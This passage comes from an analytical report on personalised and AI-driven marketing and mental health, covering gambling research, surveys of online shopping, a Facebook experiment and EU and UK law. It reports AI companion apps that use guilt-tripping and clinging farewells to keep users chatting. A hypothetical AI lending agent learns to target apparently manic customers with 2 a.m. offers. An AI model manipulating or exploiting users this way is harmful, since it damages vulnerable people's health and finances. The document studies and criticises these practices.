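Chatbots sold as friends or romantic partners are easier to audit because the behaviour in question is visible in the conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied how these apps respond when a user tries to leave, a moment that matters commercially because the session is about to end. The researchers had a language model play the part of users, chat with the companions and then say goodbye, and collected 1,200 farewells across six popular apps.

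In the first version of the paper, 43% of the replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics; in a later version, the figure was 37%. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving or said it was too soon to go. Others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a photo the companion wanted to share. A few ignored the goodbye or described the companion physically holding the user back. Rates varied widely between apps, and Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, used none of the tactics.

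The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Participants chatted with a companion, said goodbye, and received either an ordinary farewell or a manipulative one. The manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, partly because people who receive an ordinary farewell have little reason to write more. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, so an app that measures only messages and minutes would record an angry reply as a success.

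The same tactics made participants more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others. This is some evidence for the objection that manipulation is bad for business, especially when the language is needy or coercive. Replies that played on curiosity caused less resentment, so a company that measured both engagement and lost customers might drop the appeals to guilt and keep the hints about a photo. But the participants were ordinary adults who had only just started using the companion. Someone who has confided in one every night for a year might find appeals to guilt much harder to ignore.

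The audit can't show why a companion produces clingy farewells. The company could have told it to keep users talking, or trained it on a reward for longer sessions. The model could also have picked them up from fiction and romantic role-play in its training data, without any profit motive being involved. All three causes would produce the same message, so to tell them apart an auditor would need the companion's instructions, its training rewards and a copy of the model from before the reward training.

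## Health studies and surveys: does marketing damage mental health?

No court has yet decided whether Sky Betting and Gaming's marketing made RTM's gambling worse. Researchers have asked the same question about gamblers in general. They have studied the last of the four steps, damage to mental health, better in gambling than in any other case.

People with gambling problems report receiving more marketing than other gamblers and responding to it more strongly. Marketing may be making their disorder worse. The disorder may also attract marketing, because people who bet a lot have more betting accounts and look like better customers. Or people with gambling problems may notice and remember advertisements that others ignore. All three explanations can be true at once, but only the first would mean that marketing damages health.

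### Who receives gambling marketing

In *Relationships Between Exposure to Different Gambling Advertising Types*, Syvertsen, Erevik and colleagues (2021) asked 5,830 Norwegian gamblers how often they had come across different types of gambling advertising in the past year, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (about daily). On a standard nine-question test, 126 of them scored in the most serious category, problem gambling.

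| Type of advertising | No problem | Low risk | Moderate risk | Problem gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 3.48 | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| Internet | 3.05 | 3.43 | 3.68 | 3.75 |
| Emails, texts and phone calls | 1.87 | 2.22 | 2.61 | 3.08 |

The largest difference between problem gamblers and people without a gambling problem was in direct marketing, meaning emails, texts and phone calls. Problem gamblers reported receiving it about once a month on average, and people without a problem less often. The difference for television advertising was small and not statistically significant. If problem gamblers simply noticed more advertising, they should have reported more of it on television too.

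*Impact of Advertising Campaigns Among Online Gamblers* (Tessier, Romo and Zerhouni, 2021) tested memory more directly by showing 109 French gamblers nine real advertising slogans and two invented ones. Gamblers with severe problems did not recognise significantly more of the slogans than other gamblers did, but their odds of reporting that they had acted on an advertisement were 11 times those of gamblers without a problem. Because the sample was so small, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 91, so the study shows little more than the direction of the difference.

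Better attention therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason, although problem gamblers might still open texts that other people delete unread. A more obvious reason is that betting companies can text only people whose numbers they have, so someone with six betting accounts will hear from six companies.

Gambling companies also seem to make better offers to people who gamble more. In *Direct Marketing Experiences Among Individuals With Current and Lifetime Gambling Disorder*, Syvertsen, Pallesen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 12 people from Norwegian self-help groups, who said that companies gave them more free credit and relaxed the conditions on their bonuses as they gambled more. A few had agreements that returned a percentage of their losses. One man said that if he lost 100,000 kroner (about €10,000) in three days, he would probably get 5,000 or 15,000 back immediately. Getting money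 back straight after a large loss makes it easy to carry on playing.

The participants liked these offers while they were gambling, and sometimes worked out how to get better ones. When they were trying to stop, they found the same kind of marketing aggressive and said it triggered urges to gamble. A company that records only clicks and deposits would see a satisfied customer in the first period and, in the second, a lapsed customer who might respond to a good offer.

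The interviews suggest that gambling disorder attracts marketing, which then makes recovery harder. Heavy betting would lead to better offers, which would lead to more betting. But the sample was 12 people recruited through self-help groups, which is no basis for estimating how common this is. The interviewees also couldn't know whether their offers came from a machine, a member of staff or a fixed bonus scheme.

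### What patients say about advertisements

Most surveys identify gambling problems with a questionnaire, which can overstate how many people have a disorder. *Perceived Impact of Gambling Advertising can Predict Gambling Severity* (Lopez-Gonzalez, Granero and colleagues, 2024) instead studied 210 patients whom clinicians at a public hospital in the Barcelona area had diagnosed with gambling disorder. Before starting treatment, the patients rated statements such as "I am more likely to gamble after seeing a gambling advertisement".

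Patients who reported that marketing had a stronger effect on their gambling also had more severe symptoms. The correlation was 0.32, so the reported effect is associated with about 10% of the variation in severity. Patients who were more confident that they could spot marketing tactics had slightly worse symptoms too, so knowing how advertising works doesn't seem to have protected them.

The team analysed the same patients again in *The impact of gambling advertising on gambling severity* (2025), using path analysis, which estimates several links between variables at once. The link between susceptibility to advertising and the severity of gambling disorder was 0.20, on a scale similar to a correlation's. The link between susceptibility and general psychological distress, which covers symptoms such as depression and anxiety, was only 0.06 and not statistically significant.

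The paper also concludes that advertising partly explains why patients who are impulsive or have trouble managing their emotions have more severe gambling problems. Its figures don't support this well, because the estimated effects through advertising are 0.03 for impulsivity and 0.05 for emotional difficulties, and neither is statistically significant.

Neither analysis included how much advertising the patients had seen, and both used answers from a single point in time. Someone with a worse disorder may react more strongly to anything connected with gambling, such as a football match or a walk past a casino. The patients' explanations of their own behaviour may also be wrong. Torrance, John and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent gambling advertising*, point out that people tend to think advertising affects others more than themselves, which would lead them to understate its effect. A patient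 who has lost his savings might instead overstate it. Of the 210 patients, 153 gambled only in person, so most were not customers of the online companies that can personalise marketing most easily.

These reports are more useful as evidence on the earlier question of whether people in distress respond more strongly to marketing. In the Norwegian survey, problem gamblers scored 2.71 out of 4 for how much advertising increased their gambling, compared with 1.60 for gamblers without a problem. *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?*, a review of research on sports betting, also describes a study in which people harmed by gambling were more likely to say that direct marketing had led them to spend money they hadn't planned to. In the online shop example, exploitation was profitable only if distressed people responded much more strongly than others. Self-reports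 make such a difference plausible for gambling but don't measure it.

### Turning the messages off

Gambling Research Australia (2024) followed the same bettors over time and analysed 4,020 repeated observations. With each additional message from a betting company, people placed more bets, spent more and reported more harm. Gambling Research Australia concludes that the messages directly cause these increases. But companies may send more messages before big races and matches, when people would bet more anyway, or to customers who have just started betting heavily.

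*Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (Rockloff, Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the same project that addressed this problem. The researchers recruited Australians who regularly bet on sports or races and were willing to opt out of betting companies' messages. They asked about 60% of them, chosen at random, to opt out of every company's messages and send proof, such as a screenshot. Everyone then reported their betting every two days for two weeks. They also answered ten yes-or-no questions about harm, including whether they had felt distressed about their betting.

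| Average per two-day period | Still receiving messages (131 people) | Opted out (96 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets placed | 1.78 | 1.37 | −23% |
| Money bet (Australian dollars) | 26.50 | 16.20 | −39% |
| Harms reported, out of ten | 0.77 | 0.25 | −67% |

These are large effects for such a simple change, and about half of the participants were at moderate risk or already had a gambling problem. However, the analysis left out 151 people, about three in five of those asked to opt out, because they never sent proof. The 96 who remained had been organised enough to contact every betting company they used and document it, while nobody in the other group had to do this to be included. The groups being compared were therefore no longer formed by chance.

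To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose the messages had no effect and the 96 people would have bet $16.20 per period anyway. If about two in five people in the other group were equally organised and bet the same amount, the rest of that group would have to bet about $33 to produce its average of $26.50. People who don't follow instructions could plausibly bet twice as much as people who do. To explain the result for harm in the same way, they would have to report more than four times as many harms, which is less plausible.

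The groups' answers also differed before the experiment, when 49% of those who opted out were at moderate risk or had a gambling problem, compared with 54% of the others. Part of the effect is therefore probably real, but it is likely smaller than the table suggests. Some of it may also come from the act of opting out, because a person who has just told six betting companies to stop writing may decide to take a break from betting, whether or not the messages stop.

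The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and two weeks is too short to show whether anyone's disorder improved. The study is still the most direct evidence that marketing to individuals can cause distress, because the researchers changed what people received and then asked about harm.

Television provides a better-controlled comparison. ITV and the BBC shared the British broadcasts of the 2022 football World Cup. ITV showed gambling advertisements before and after matches, while the BBC carries no advertising. Viewers couldn't choose which channel showed a match. In *The effect of television advertising on gambling behaviour*, McGrane, Pryce and colleagues (2026) surveyed 365 men in England, aged 18 to 45, who regularly bet on football. Over 48 matches, the men placed 16% to 24% more bets around games on ITV than around those on the BBC, depending on how many minutes before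 and after the match the researchers counted.

The two channels' matches were similar in length, viewing figures and the gap between the teams' rankings. But with only 48 matches, a few unusually exciting ones on ITV could explain some of the difference. The study also measured bets, not health. For ethical reasons, it excluded men with a history of gambling problems, the group that matters most here. Even so, 11% of the sample scored in the highest risk category.

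ITV showed every viewer the same few advertisements. If those advertisements increased betting, gambling advertising can work without detecting anyone's weakness. Changes in the law suggest something similar. *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm* summarises Bouguettaya and colleagues' 2020 review of 24 studies. The most reliable evidence came from places where governments had cut, banned or expanded gambling advertising, and it showed a larger response to more advertising. The review found few experiments and few studies that followed people over time.

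Gambling marketing therefore probably makes some people bet more, and may well cause some of them distress within days. There is much less evidence that it causes gambling disorder or worsens it over months. None of these studies separates the effect of personalising messages from the effect of receiving messages at all.

### Spending during illness

Overspending can be a symptom of distress as well as a cause. The clinical psychologist Tom Richardson, who has bipolar disorder, notes that the diagnostic criteria for mania include excessive involvement in pleasurable activities. Murray's *How does your mental health affect your spending?* gives results from the launch survey of the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a British charity. More than 5,000 people, 93% of respondents, said they spent more when they were unwell. One man with bipolar disorder collected bibles, stationery and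 backpacks during manic episodes. People who have had this problem are probably more likely to answer such a survey, so the 93% doesn't apply to everyone with a mental illness.

The charity's later work used a national poll of 2,000 people, which makes it more reliable. Holkar and Lees (2020), in *Convenience at a cost*, compared online shoppers who had had a mental health problem in the past two years with those who had never had one:

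| In the past year | Recent mental health problem | Never had one |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more than they could afford when shopping online | 29% | 12% |
| Felt stressed as a result of shopping online | 31% | 11% |
| Felt a "buzz" or high as a result of shopping online | 37% | 19% |

The charity also surveyed its own panel of people with experience of mental illness. Among 131 who had felt unable to control their online spending, 63% had cut back on essentials as a result, and 56% had fallen seriously behind with bills or debts. Some described a cycle in which low mood led them to buy something, which then made them feel guilty and even lower.

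It is less clear how much marketing contributed to the overspending. Mental illness can cause overspending on its own, and people with mental health problems have lower incomes on average, so they can afford less. Holkar and Lees blame the design of shopping sites, including personalisation, pressure to buy and very quick payment. In the poll, 54% of people with a recent mental health problem agreed that sites make overspending too easy. But the poll compared groups of people rather than kinds of site, so it can't show what would happen if a shop removed any of these features. It also took place in October 2020, when the pandemic had changed how people shopped and how they felt.

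Online shopping helped many of the same people. In the charity's panel, 59% found it useful when they were unwell, and some relied on it because anxiety kept them out of shops. Others said it gave them more time to think than they had at a till. Any remedy that made online shopping harder for everyone with a mental illness would take away these benefits.

The evidence on body image is weaker because the interviews by Gak and colleagues about weight-loss advertisements had no comparison group. Researchers could get better evidence by recruiting people in recovery from an eating disorder, blocking these advertisements for a random half of them, and comparing the two groups' symptoms some months later.

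### Facebook users who never saw advertisements

The largest experiment on living without online advertisements found almost no difference in how much users valued Facebook with and without them. Since 2013, Facebook has kept advertisements out of the newsfeeds of a random 0.5% of its users for as long as they have their accounts. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared the value these users place on Facebook with the value placed on it by users who see advertisements.

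In 2022, researchers surveyed 53,083 Facebook users in 13 countries, some from the group without advertisements and some from the rest. Each person received a random offer of between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, and was told that a random selection of those who accepted would get the money if they stayed away. From the answers, the researchers calculated the amount that half of each group would accept, which was $31.95 for users without advertisements and $31.04 for users with them. The study was large enough to detect a difference of about $3.18, or 10%, so advertisements can't have made Facebook much worse for the typical user. They may make up for the annoyance by helping people find things they want.

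This is good evidence against the claim that online advertising makes most people miserable. Five of the seven authors worked for Meta during the research, but a large effect would have been hard to hide with such a simple design. The low response rate is a more practical problem. Only 3.1% of people who saw the survey invitation in the group without advertisements answered it, compared with 2.4% in the other group, so the people who answered may differ between the groups. Users without advertisements on Facebook also still saw them on television and other websites.

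The study provides much less evidence about a small vulnerable group, because it compared medians, which depend only on the people in the middle. If advertisements harmed 1% of users so badly that they came to value Facebook at nothing, about half of those users would have been below the median already. Only about one user in 200 would drop below it, and the median would probably fall by less than the study could reliably detect.

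The price that people put on Facebook is also a poor guide to their health. A woman in a manic episode who buys something from every third advertisement may think Facebook is wonderful. If she is depressed about her debts a month later, she may blame herself or the shops. The advertisements that harmed her could therefore raise the price she gives in the survey.

The experiment could answer the health question fairly cheaply because the two groups, the difficult part to set up, already exist. Meta could send both groups a standard depression questionnaire and a few questions about debt and gambling. With 25,000 people in each group, the survey could detect an increase in severe symptoms from 5% to about 5.5%, as long as similar kinds of people answered in both groups. This would measure the effect of years of automatically targeted advertising, but not of advertisements that an AI system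 writes for one person.

### A trial of AI-personalised marketing

None of these studies measured people's mental health after they received marketing personalised by an AI system. Rockloff and colleagues believe theirs was the first field experiment on how direct betting messages affect behaviour and harm, so a similar trial of AI-personalised marketing would probably also be the first of its kind. Until someone runs one, the case for the fourth step depends on evidence from older, cruder kinds of marketing.

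A good trial could extend the earlier proposal for a betting company to stop sending bonus offers to a random half of its customers. Instead of two groups, it would need three:

1. Customers who continue to receive the AI system's personalised messages.
2. Customers who receive the same number of messages at fixed times, with the same wording for everyone.
3. Customers who receive no marketing.

Comparing people who receive personalised messages with people who receive none would measure the harm from the company's marketing as a whole. No study of gambling has yet isolated what personalisation adds, but comparing the personalised group with a group who all receive the same messages would measure it. If both groups that receive messages do equally badly, the problem is marketing in general, and a rule against personalisation would achieve little.

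Customers would fill in questionnaires on depression, anxiety and gambling problems before the trial and for at least a year afterwards. Independent researchers would publish their analysis plan in advance and analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, even people who ignored every message. They would also need the system's logs to check whether it had learned to treat distressed customers differently. Without the logs, they could not tell whether a harmful result came from the system exploiting customers' distress or just from sending everyone better offers.

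Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 10% of at-risk customers who get personalised messages become seriously worse in a year, compared with 8% of those who get no messages. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would need about 3,200 at-risk customers in each group. If personalisation accounts for only half of that difference, detecting its effect would take about 13,500 in each. Researchers would also have to persuade participants to keep answering questions about their mental health, and those doing worst might be the first to stop. In countries with national health records, researchers could ask for permission to use those instead.

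Large betting companies and advertising platforms have enough customers for a trial but little reason to volunteer. A company that identified its at-risk customers for a trial could no longer say it didn't know about them, which mattered a great deal in the English gambling cases. A regulator would probably have to order the trial or offer some legal protection to a company that agreed to it.

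## What the law forbids and where it is uncertain

Suppose an online lender in the EU lets an AI marketing agent decide which customers get loan offers, and when. The agent gets a reward for every loan a customer accepts. From messages to the lender's chat assistant, it learns that people who write long, fast messages about big plans in the small hours often accept an offer that arrives at 2 a.m. Some of these people are manic. One woman borrows €8,000 for a business, loses interest in it within a month, and then becomes depressed over the debt. Everything in the offer was true, and nobody at the lender told the agent to look for mania or mentioned it in the software.

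Several existing laws could apply to this hypothetical case, though legislators did not write them with such a case in mind. Most depend on what the lender intended, what it knew, or whether it held data about her health, all of which are hard to establish when a system has learned the pattern by itself.

### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, explains that the bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and that authorities must assess each case individually. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Two of the bans are relevant to the loan offers:

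| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have | Materially distorts it |
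| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

In both bans, the distortion can be either the system's objective or merely its effect.

The woman could read the 2 a.m. offer, so it wasn't subliminal, and it didn't deceive her. Article 5(1)(a) therefore applies only if choosing her and that hour counts as a "purposefully manipulative" technique. Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the Act, extends manipulation to techniques that people notice but "are not able to control or resist". This supports her case, since it describes an expensive offer during mania quite well.

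The word "purposefully" helps the lender, since nobody there meant to manipulate anyone. Under the recital, the companies involved don't need to have intended significant harm. This doesn't fully answer the lender's point, because a company can use a manipulative technique on purpose without wanting to hurt anyone. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the Commission interprets the word broadly to include techniques that objectively aim to undermine a person's free choice, and accepts that a system can learn them in training.

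The recital makes an allowance for distortion that comes from outside the system and that the company could not reasonably have foreseen or prevented. In its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the European Commission likewise expects suppliers to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable harmful behaviour, and companies that use the systems not to bypass them. A lender would struggle to call this behaviour unforeseeable, because Williams and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained on users' approval can learn to single out vulnerable users. The agent's pattern also came from inside the system.

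### Is mania a listed vulnerability?

Article 5(1)(b) protects only people whose vulnerability comes from their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't list mental illness. Otherwise it seems the easier provision to rely on, because it doesn't contain the word "purposefully".

The recital takes its definition of disability from an EU directive on accessibility. That definition covers long-term mental impairments which, together with various barriers, may hinder a person from participating fully and equally in society. Bipolar disorder can plausibly meet it because it usually lasts for life, even though each episode lasts only weeks or months. In a 2013 employment case, the EU's Court of Justice also accepted that an illness can be a disability if it limits someone for a long time.

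The definition is a poor fit for some people who may be just as easy to sell to at 2 a.m. but have no long-term impairment, such as a man whose first manic episode is a side effect of steroid tablets, or someone who is grieving or exhausted after a week without sleep. The Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness from the "social or economic situation" category because anyone can experience it, but leave open the possibility that exploiting it breaks Article 5(1)(a). The category includes temporary unemployment and heavy debt, so the woman might have a clearer case if the agent had targeted her because she was already in debt.

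The lender could also argue that the agent exploited a habit rather than a disability. Nurses on night shifts and students with deadlines send late messages too, so most of the people it picked out were probably not manic. The counterargument is that the article protects individuals as well as groups and requires only an effect. If the offer worked on this woman because she was manic, it shouldn't matter that many other people received it and deleted it. That seems the better reading, but a court could take the narrower one.

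*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site about the draft Act, argued that any psychological difference becomes a vulnerability once somebody measures and exploits it. It also asked legislators to look beyond subliminal techniques and to recognise harm to people's time and autonomy, but they adopted only the first suggestion. The article's definition of vulnerability would protect the man on steroids, but it would also count an extravert who sees a lively lipstick advertisement as vulnerable. The law would then rely almost entirely on the requirement of harm to distinguish exploitation from ordinary marketing.

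### Distortion, harm and ordinary advertising

Proving distortion requires showing that the offer changed what people did. AIPPI's *Harmful Manipulation, Deception and Exploitation* points out that the AI Act's wording resembles that of the EU's older law on unfair commercial practices, under which the test is also whether a person took a decision they would not have taken otherwise. In most marketing cases nobody knows whether that happened, but an agent that runs experiments produces the evidence itself.

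Suppose it sent offers to these late-night writers at random times, and 10% accepted at 2 a.m. and 2% at noon. About four in five of the night-time loans would have depended on the hour. A regulator could use that figure to show an effect on the group. The figure doesn't show which borrowers would have borrowed anyway, but a four-in-five chance might be enough for the woman in a civil claim, where courts generally ask what is more likely than not. RTM had no such figure in the claim against Sky Betting and Gaming, where the court has not yet reached the question of causation.

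The harm must be significant. The recital mentions "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on physical health, psychological health or financial interests, and includes harm that builds up over time. A debt of €8,000 and a depressive episode would probably qualify, but a €50 loan repaid the next morning would not, even if the agent had chosen the borrower in the same way. The wording on accumulated harm may cover someone who takes out one such loan a week. It is less likely to cover an agent that causes a small loss to each of a hundred thousand people.

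The recital ends by stating that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not, in themselves, harmful manipulation. The lender can rely on this only if it complies with all the other laws that apply to its offers. The Commission stresses in its guidelines that a system the AI Act permits may still break data-protection or consumer law. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the guidelines, concludes that the bans are unlikely to catch most standard commercial advertising, though some of the Commission's examples of forbidden practices involve advertisements.

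### Platforms and inferred health data

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services in the EU and places extra duties on platforms that spread users' content to the public. Article 26(3) forbids those platforms to show advertisements based on profiling with special category data, which includes health data. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a think tank that works with industry, emphasises that no legal basis overrides this ban, so platforms can't show these advertisements even with the user's consent. Article 28(2) forbids platforms to show advertisements based on profiling to anyone they know with reasonable certainty to be a minor.

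Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risk that their services seriously damage people's mental well-being. This duty addresses the harm from personalised manipulation better than most rules do, because the platform itself must look for the problem and nobody has to prove what happened to an individual customer. But neither this duty nor the advertising bans cover a lender that sends offers through its own app. If the lender advertised on Instagram instead, and Meta's delivery optimisation showed the ads to the same people, the Digital Services Act would apply to Meta.

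Someone would still have to decide whether a pattern of late, fast messages is health data. This matters even more under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to the lender directly. The GDPR forbids companies from using health data except on certain grounds, and the only realistic one for marketing is explicit consent. Ticking a general box for "personalised offers" would probably not count as explicit consent.

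The Court of Justice has interpreted special category data broadly. In 2022 it held that a spouse's name can count, because a reader can deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that data can count even if the deduction is wrong or the company isn't seeking the sensitive information. In 2024 it held that an online order for a pharmacy medicine is health data even if the medicine might be for somebody else.

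These rulings favour the woman, but they don't settle her case. A person who saw the spouse's name or the medicine order could draw the conclusion by common sense. The agent has only numerical weights on message length and time of day, and a person who read them could conclude nothing about anyone's health. If every weak correlation counted, almost all behavioural data would become health data. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, late-night use of ChatGPT was more common among people with more depressive symptoms, but few people would call the time of a single message a medical record. The content of her messages may reveal more about her health, since a friend who read ten of them in a row might well be worried.

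Another GDPR rule, Article 22, applies whether or not health data is used. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. Most advertising doesn't have such an effect, but guidance that Europe's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 gives an example very close to the loan case, in which someone in financial difficulties regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans, accepts them and gets further into debt. The authorities also treat the use of known vulnerabilities as a reason to consider an advertisement's effect significant. One offer at 2 a.m. is weaker evidence of a significant effect than a long series would be.

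Everyone has an absolute right to stop a company from using their data for direct marketing. While well, a person with bipolar disorder can use this right to protect themselves during the next episode, if they know in advance which companies to write to.

### The UK regulator's report on advertising agents

UK law still resembles the GDPR in most of these respects. On 13 November 2026 the ICO published its findings on language models and agents in online advertising. Its main conclusion is that these systems create no new set of data-protection requirements, though they can change how companies need to understand and apply the existing ones.

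The ICO also concluded that a company remains responsible for a campaign that an agent runs or optimises. As automation increases, the company has to show that it understands and oversees the systems it builds, buys or uses. The lender therefore couldn't defend itself by blaming the agent. If it had bought the agent from a software company, a contractual promise of compliance wouldn't be enough either, because the ICO wants evidence about data sources, purposes and controls.

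On health, the ICO warns that these systems may combine conversations with behaviour to infer things that people never revealed and wouldn't expect anyone to infer. Companies need to know what goes into the system and which inferences influence the choice of advertisement, including whether special category data is involved. Under the ICO's older guidance, whether an inference counts as special category data depends on how certain it is and whether the company draws it deliberately. The lender's agent made an uncertain inference that nobody chose to make, which is worse than that guidance seems to anticipate. The duty to know what the system infers narrows this gap, but only if the lender can find out.

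The report applies existing law and isn't a new code, though the ICO plans to use it in upcoming guidance on agents and automated decisions. It also identifies possible benefits, since some new advertising models involve fewer intermediaries and less personal data.

Financial regulation may protect a British borrower better than data protection law does. Since 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty has required lenders to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, and the authority's guidance lists poor mental health among the causes of vulnerability. The duty covers outcomes, so it applies whether or not a timestamp counts as health data. A shop that sells handbags at 2 a.m. is not under this duty, but it must comply with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which recognises that people can be vulnerable because of their mental health or circumstances.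 The competition regulator can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the consumer rules it enforces.

### Unfair practices and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU's general law on selling, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, bans misleading and aggressive practices. It lets authorities judge a practice from the point of view of a vulnerable group it affects. It lists mental infirmity, age and credulity as causes of vulnerability, so mania is easier to bring under the directive than under the AI Act.

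The directive's rules on aggressive practices nearly cover the loan case. One sign of an aggressive practice is that a trader exploits a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the customer's judgement. However, the trader must be aware of that circumstance, and the lender wasn't. Liability in the English gambling cases also depended partly on what the company knew. The Commission's 2021 guidance gives the example of a trader who notices that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and uses this to time emotional advertisements. That trader knows about the mood, but an agent may produce the same advertisement when all it has is a higher score for the teenager that evening.

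On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the directive. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists risks to consumers' mental and physical well-being, as well as to their money, among the reasons for the change. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal, and its rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, so they could not affect any company before late 2027.

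EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through the draft article by article. Several parts would change the loan case:

- **Article 5(3)** would define vulnerability to include any specific misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a person's judgement. Mania clearly qualifies, with or without a diagnosis.
- **Article 10** would forbid every trader, and not only platforms, to run an online interface that is likely to manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It might cover an offer inside the lender's app, but an email is a less obvious fit.
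- **Article 12** would extend the DSA's bans on advertising with special category data, and on profiling minors, to traders in general. The lender would then face the ban directly, if the agent's data counted as health data.
- **Article 13** would forbid personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. This would matter if the agent also learned to raise the interest rate at night.

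In cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The rule that would fit best is a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured one, but Article 12 of the draft doesn't include it. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes the Commission's earlier concern about advertising that uses information on emotional or financial distress. The Centre for Future Generations had asked the Commission to go further and treat any use of information about mental states for persuasion, pricing or keeping users engaged as an unfair practice. It also wanted personalisation based on children's emotions to be off by default.

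The request would solve the problem of diagnosis, because stress and tiredness are also mental states, but the problem of the missing label would remain. A lender could say that its agent uses message times and has no data on mental states, and a regulator would need a test for when using message times amounts to using mental states. A rule about effects, such as the draft's Article 10, avoids this difficulty but requires proof of the effect.

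Articles 12 and 13 also don't require traders to process extra data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. According to the same blog, this and the "reasonable certainty" threshold make the bans narrower than they appear. A lender that never checks whether its customers are vulnerable faces less legal risk than one that does. But requiring checks would force every lender to screen its customers for mania, which many customers would find more objectionable than the advertisements.

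### Too weak or too strict?

Supporters of stronger consumer protection disagree about how good the proposal is. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) supports clearer limits. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances rather than membership of a fixed category. They leave AI agents and personalised prices for later scrutiny.

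Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that too much still depends on users protecting themselves. Her main example is addictive features such as autoplay and engagement streaks, for which companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Among people who supported EU action in the consultation, 58% wanted such features to be opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal expects the switches to end up like cookie banners, which annoyed people so much that the annoyance became an argument for weakening privacy law.

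An off switch is a particularly poor safeguard for people with mania, because they are least likely to want it during an episode, when they most need it, and might turn the offers back on. Domínguez de Olazábal also argues that exhaustion, loneliness and money worries change how people respond to commercial pressure. Under Article 5(3), those states would count only if they were serious enough to impair a person's judgement, so a customer who is merely tired might get no extra protection.

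Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance*, calls the proposal a patchwork that leaves people unprotected against online tracking and the trade in their data. This criticism applies more strongly to an advertising platform than to the lender, whose agent learned from messages customers sent to the lender itself.

Businesses object to new rules for different reasons. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing law deals with these harms. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership warns that rules based on categories of vulnerability, such as health, would conflict with the GDPR and the DSA and create legal uncertainty. EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that three retail associations want lawmakers to focus on enforcement and real gaps, and to spare businesses that already comply.

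The loan case supports these objections only in part. Existing law would probably cover a lender that deliberately looked for manic customers, so a new ban would add little except clarity. It is much less certain to cover a lender whose agent found such customers without the lender noticing, because many of the rules depend on purpose or awareness. This is a real gap of the kind the retailers reasonably emphasise.

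Marketers also fear losing personalisation that people like. FEDMA's *Digital Fairness Act Consultation response* (2025), from the European marketing industry's federation, opposes a single switch for refusing or accepting all personalised advertising, and says it would conflict with existing privacy rules. In the economic model by Liu and colleagues, data sharing can benefit consumers overall even when it hurts those with the least self-control, which gives some support to the marketers' fear.

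A broad ban on using mental-state data could stop a lender from helping a customer. If its software noticed the pattern in the woman's messages and suggested waiting until morning before borrowing, it would be using information about her mental state to influence her. A well-drafted rule would need an exception for messages that slow a customer down or reduce what she spends, and it would have to stop companies from using that exception to disguise a softer sales pitch.

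### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of these EU laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

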